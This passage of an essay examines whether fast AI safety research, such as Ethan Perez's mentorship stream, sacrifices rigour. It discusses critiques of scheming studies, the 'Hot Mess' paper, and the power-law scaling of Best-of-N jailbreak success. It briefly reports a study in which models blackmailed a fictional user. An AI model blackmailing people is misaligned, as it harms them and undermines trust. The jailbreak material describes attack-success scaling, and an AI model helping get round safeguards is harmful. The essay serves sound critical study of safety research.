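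Dropping bad ideas early may even make the research more honest. A team that has spent three months on an idea has a much stronger reason than one that has spent a day to keep analysing the data until something turns up. But Perez also wants collaborators who can improve a metric when they try to, and a fellow who hopes for a good reference has some reason to stop checking the result once the metric improves.

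### The complaint about scheming research

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute complained directly about speed in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimp called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

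Summerfield and colleagues think many scheming studies also rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory and exaggerate their findings. In a typical study, a model receives conflicting instructions within a menacing story, and the researchers treat its wavering as sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest, as a comparison, telling the model to recommend one dessert and then mentioning that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its behavior in the original study seemed sinister because of the story.

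They accept that adding every possible control could delay a study until newer models have made it less useful, but they think "the scales have been tipped excessively towards speed".

They are criticizing scheming research, not Perez's stream, and they say that not every criticism applies to every paper. The two overlap, though, and their examples include a 2023 paper Perez co-wrote on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They object that research on this question has no baseline for how often a model should mention a hint it used. Their own paper is inconsistent about how often models did so. One passage says models mentioned the hint in 20–30% of cases, and another says they failed to mention it in 20–30%.

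Some of the researchers whose work was criticized replied in Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, and Summerfield and colleagues had indeed praised the control condition in his December 2024 paper. Aengus Lynch, who co-led *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, had since led a study in which models blackmailed a fictional user. He said his team kept removing the harmless options until the harmful one was the best way for the model to reach its goal, because he wanted a shocking demonstration that would teach people about the risks. Since this design was deliberate, his team would probably have chosen it even with an extra year to work.

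Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, considers such demonstrations a valid way to inform policymakers but wants researchers to keep them separate from scientific measurement. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, he finds the main recommendations of Summerfield and colleagues hard to argue with. He also worked on a review of 445 AI evaluations across many subjects, which found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports. These weaknesses are common well outside AI safety, so speed in one mentorship stream can't be the main cause.

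Mindermann expects the field to keep needing both fast exploration and more rigorous work. The two conflict less than one might think in Perez's kind of research, because adding a control condition often means changing a sentence in a prompt and running the experiment for another night. Thinking of the right control takes longer, and a fellow hurrying to the next experiment may not take the time.

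### A criticised paper from the fellowship

Critics have also objected to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the first Anthropic Fellows Program whose five authors include Perez and Henry Sleight. The paper examines whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently. It splits models' errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

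One response, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accuses the team of switching between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. A second, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. If that is right, the experiments can't support the conclusion, however carefully the team ran them.

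The fellows did this research in summer 2025 and published it in February 2026, so they didn't rush it out in weeks. Both objections concern interpretation. A sceptical reader might have answered them before publication, but reviewing the code or using a larger sample would not have.

The episode also supports releasing work early so that others can check it. Outsiders found weaknesses that the authors had missed or judged unimportant. The first critic admitted writing in a hurry, and then corrected parts of the critique after a reader objected to how it described the paper's results.

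This kind of checking depends on people reading the paper. A preprint by unknown authors can easily go unchecked, while a paper with Anthropic's name on it is more likely to attract critics.

### Choosing questions that give quick results

A paper can be correct and still not matter much. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field rewards people for working on easy problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or a similar programme. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on AI debate and produces small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most people in the field are like Bob, whether or not his problem is important.

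Wentworth is describing the whole field, and MATS is only one of the routes he mentions, but his account fits Perez's stream rather well. John Hughes worked on debate as a MATS fellow with Perez. Perez also tells people that it's fine to switch projects when the current one brings diminishing returns, and a four-month fellowship has little room for a question that may yield nothing in its first year. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another noted that funders can't easily tell such a person from someone who is stuck.

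Another commenter thought Wentworth was dismissing partial progress because it wasn't a full solution, and compared him to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching until the networks outperformed their methods. Wentworth replied that he expects most work in any field to be poor, but objects that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. The commenter answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI generally, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be important.

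Others defended experiments because they give feedback. A theorist can spend years on elegant mathematics without finding out whether it will ever be useful, while a fellow who runs an experiment every night finds out sooner which ideas fail. A later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is people sensibly prioritising problems they can make progress on.

Wentworth assumes that the field mostly works on easy problems, and links to other essays for the argument. He explains convincingly how short programmes could favour such problems, and concedes that they might be the right ones to work on. The mentors choose most of the questions in this stream, so whether his criticism applies depends largely on whether they mostly choose ones that will produce a paper by the end of the fellowship. If they choose well, a fellow can do useful work in four months on part of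 a problem that will take ten years.

### What happened to the power law

One claim in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* can be followed for almost two years. Hughes and colleagues reported that success rose with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. They saw the pattern only after changing the measure they plotted, and a team can find a pattern by luck if it has enough measures to choose from.

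The researchers checked by hand every output that their automated grader had flagged as a success, reported many failed experiments in an appendix, and claimed only that the pattern was "power-law-like". They also used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after as many as 10,000, and their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The predictions would probably have been worse if the pattern had come only from the choice of plot.

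The pattern is still puzzling because, if a model solves a maths problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. This declines exponentially, which is eventually much faster than a power law. Averaging over problems of different difficulty changes how the failure rate declines. The table gives the failure rates for three problems that a model solves with probability 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per try.

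| Tries | Easy (0.5) | Medium (0.05) | Hard (0.005) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | about 0% | 0.6% | 61% | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in tries would divide the average failure rate by the same number. Here it divides the average by 1.6, then 2.5, then about 90. The average falls slowly at first because the harder problems keep it up after the model has solved the easy one. By 100 tries, nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problem, so the average then falls as sharply as that problem's failure rate.

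A lasting power law needs a steady supply of harder and harder problems. If a huge set of problems had success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries would be 1/(k + 1). That gives about 9% after 10 tries, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000, nearly a tenfold drop each time.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that, for large k and under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. They used the same measure as *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare. On 128 real maths problems, they found that this measure fell exponentially for each problem but followed a power law when success rates were averaged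 across problems. Another team had already reported the power law for maths, so the evidence for it didn't come from a single paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues posted their explanation in February 2025, about two months after the original preprint. They reused the preprint's data, and six of them had worked on it, so this was more follow-up work than an outside check. They also suspect that clean power laws attract more attention than messier patterns, which would make clean power laws look more common than they are.

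A more independent challenge came in September 2026 from Biroli's *Escaping Alignment*, which found that the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, so no single power law fits. For the maths problems, this means the very hard ones are rarer than a power law requires. Biroli fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts and used it to predict the failure rate at up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, while Biroli's own formula was off by a factor of less than 1.25. Other researchers had reported that the decline becomes exponential after many attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test set, an effect similar to the one in the last row of the table.

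Biroli tested small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters), used one main dataset and mostly varied the inputs differently from the original paper. The original power law may therefore hold better for the larger models that Hughes and colleagues tested. Biroli's automated judges also gave conflicting results. People who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, though the drift also appeared with a stricter judge.

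But their own results already showed signs of the problem. They noted that success on some models seemed to improve faster than a power law, and that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. A steepening curve would produce both. A power law now looks like a useful approximation over a limited range. The more practical finding, that results from a small number of attempts roughly predict the result of ten times as many, has held up better.

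With two more months, the team might have included the explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues found. It would probably have needed much longer to find the drift, since Biroli's challenge came about nine months after the peer-reviewed version.
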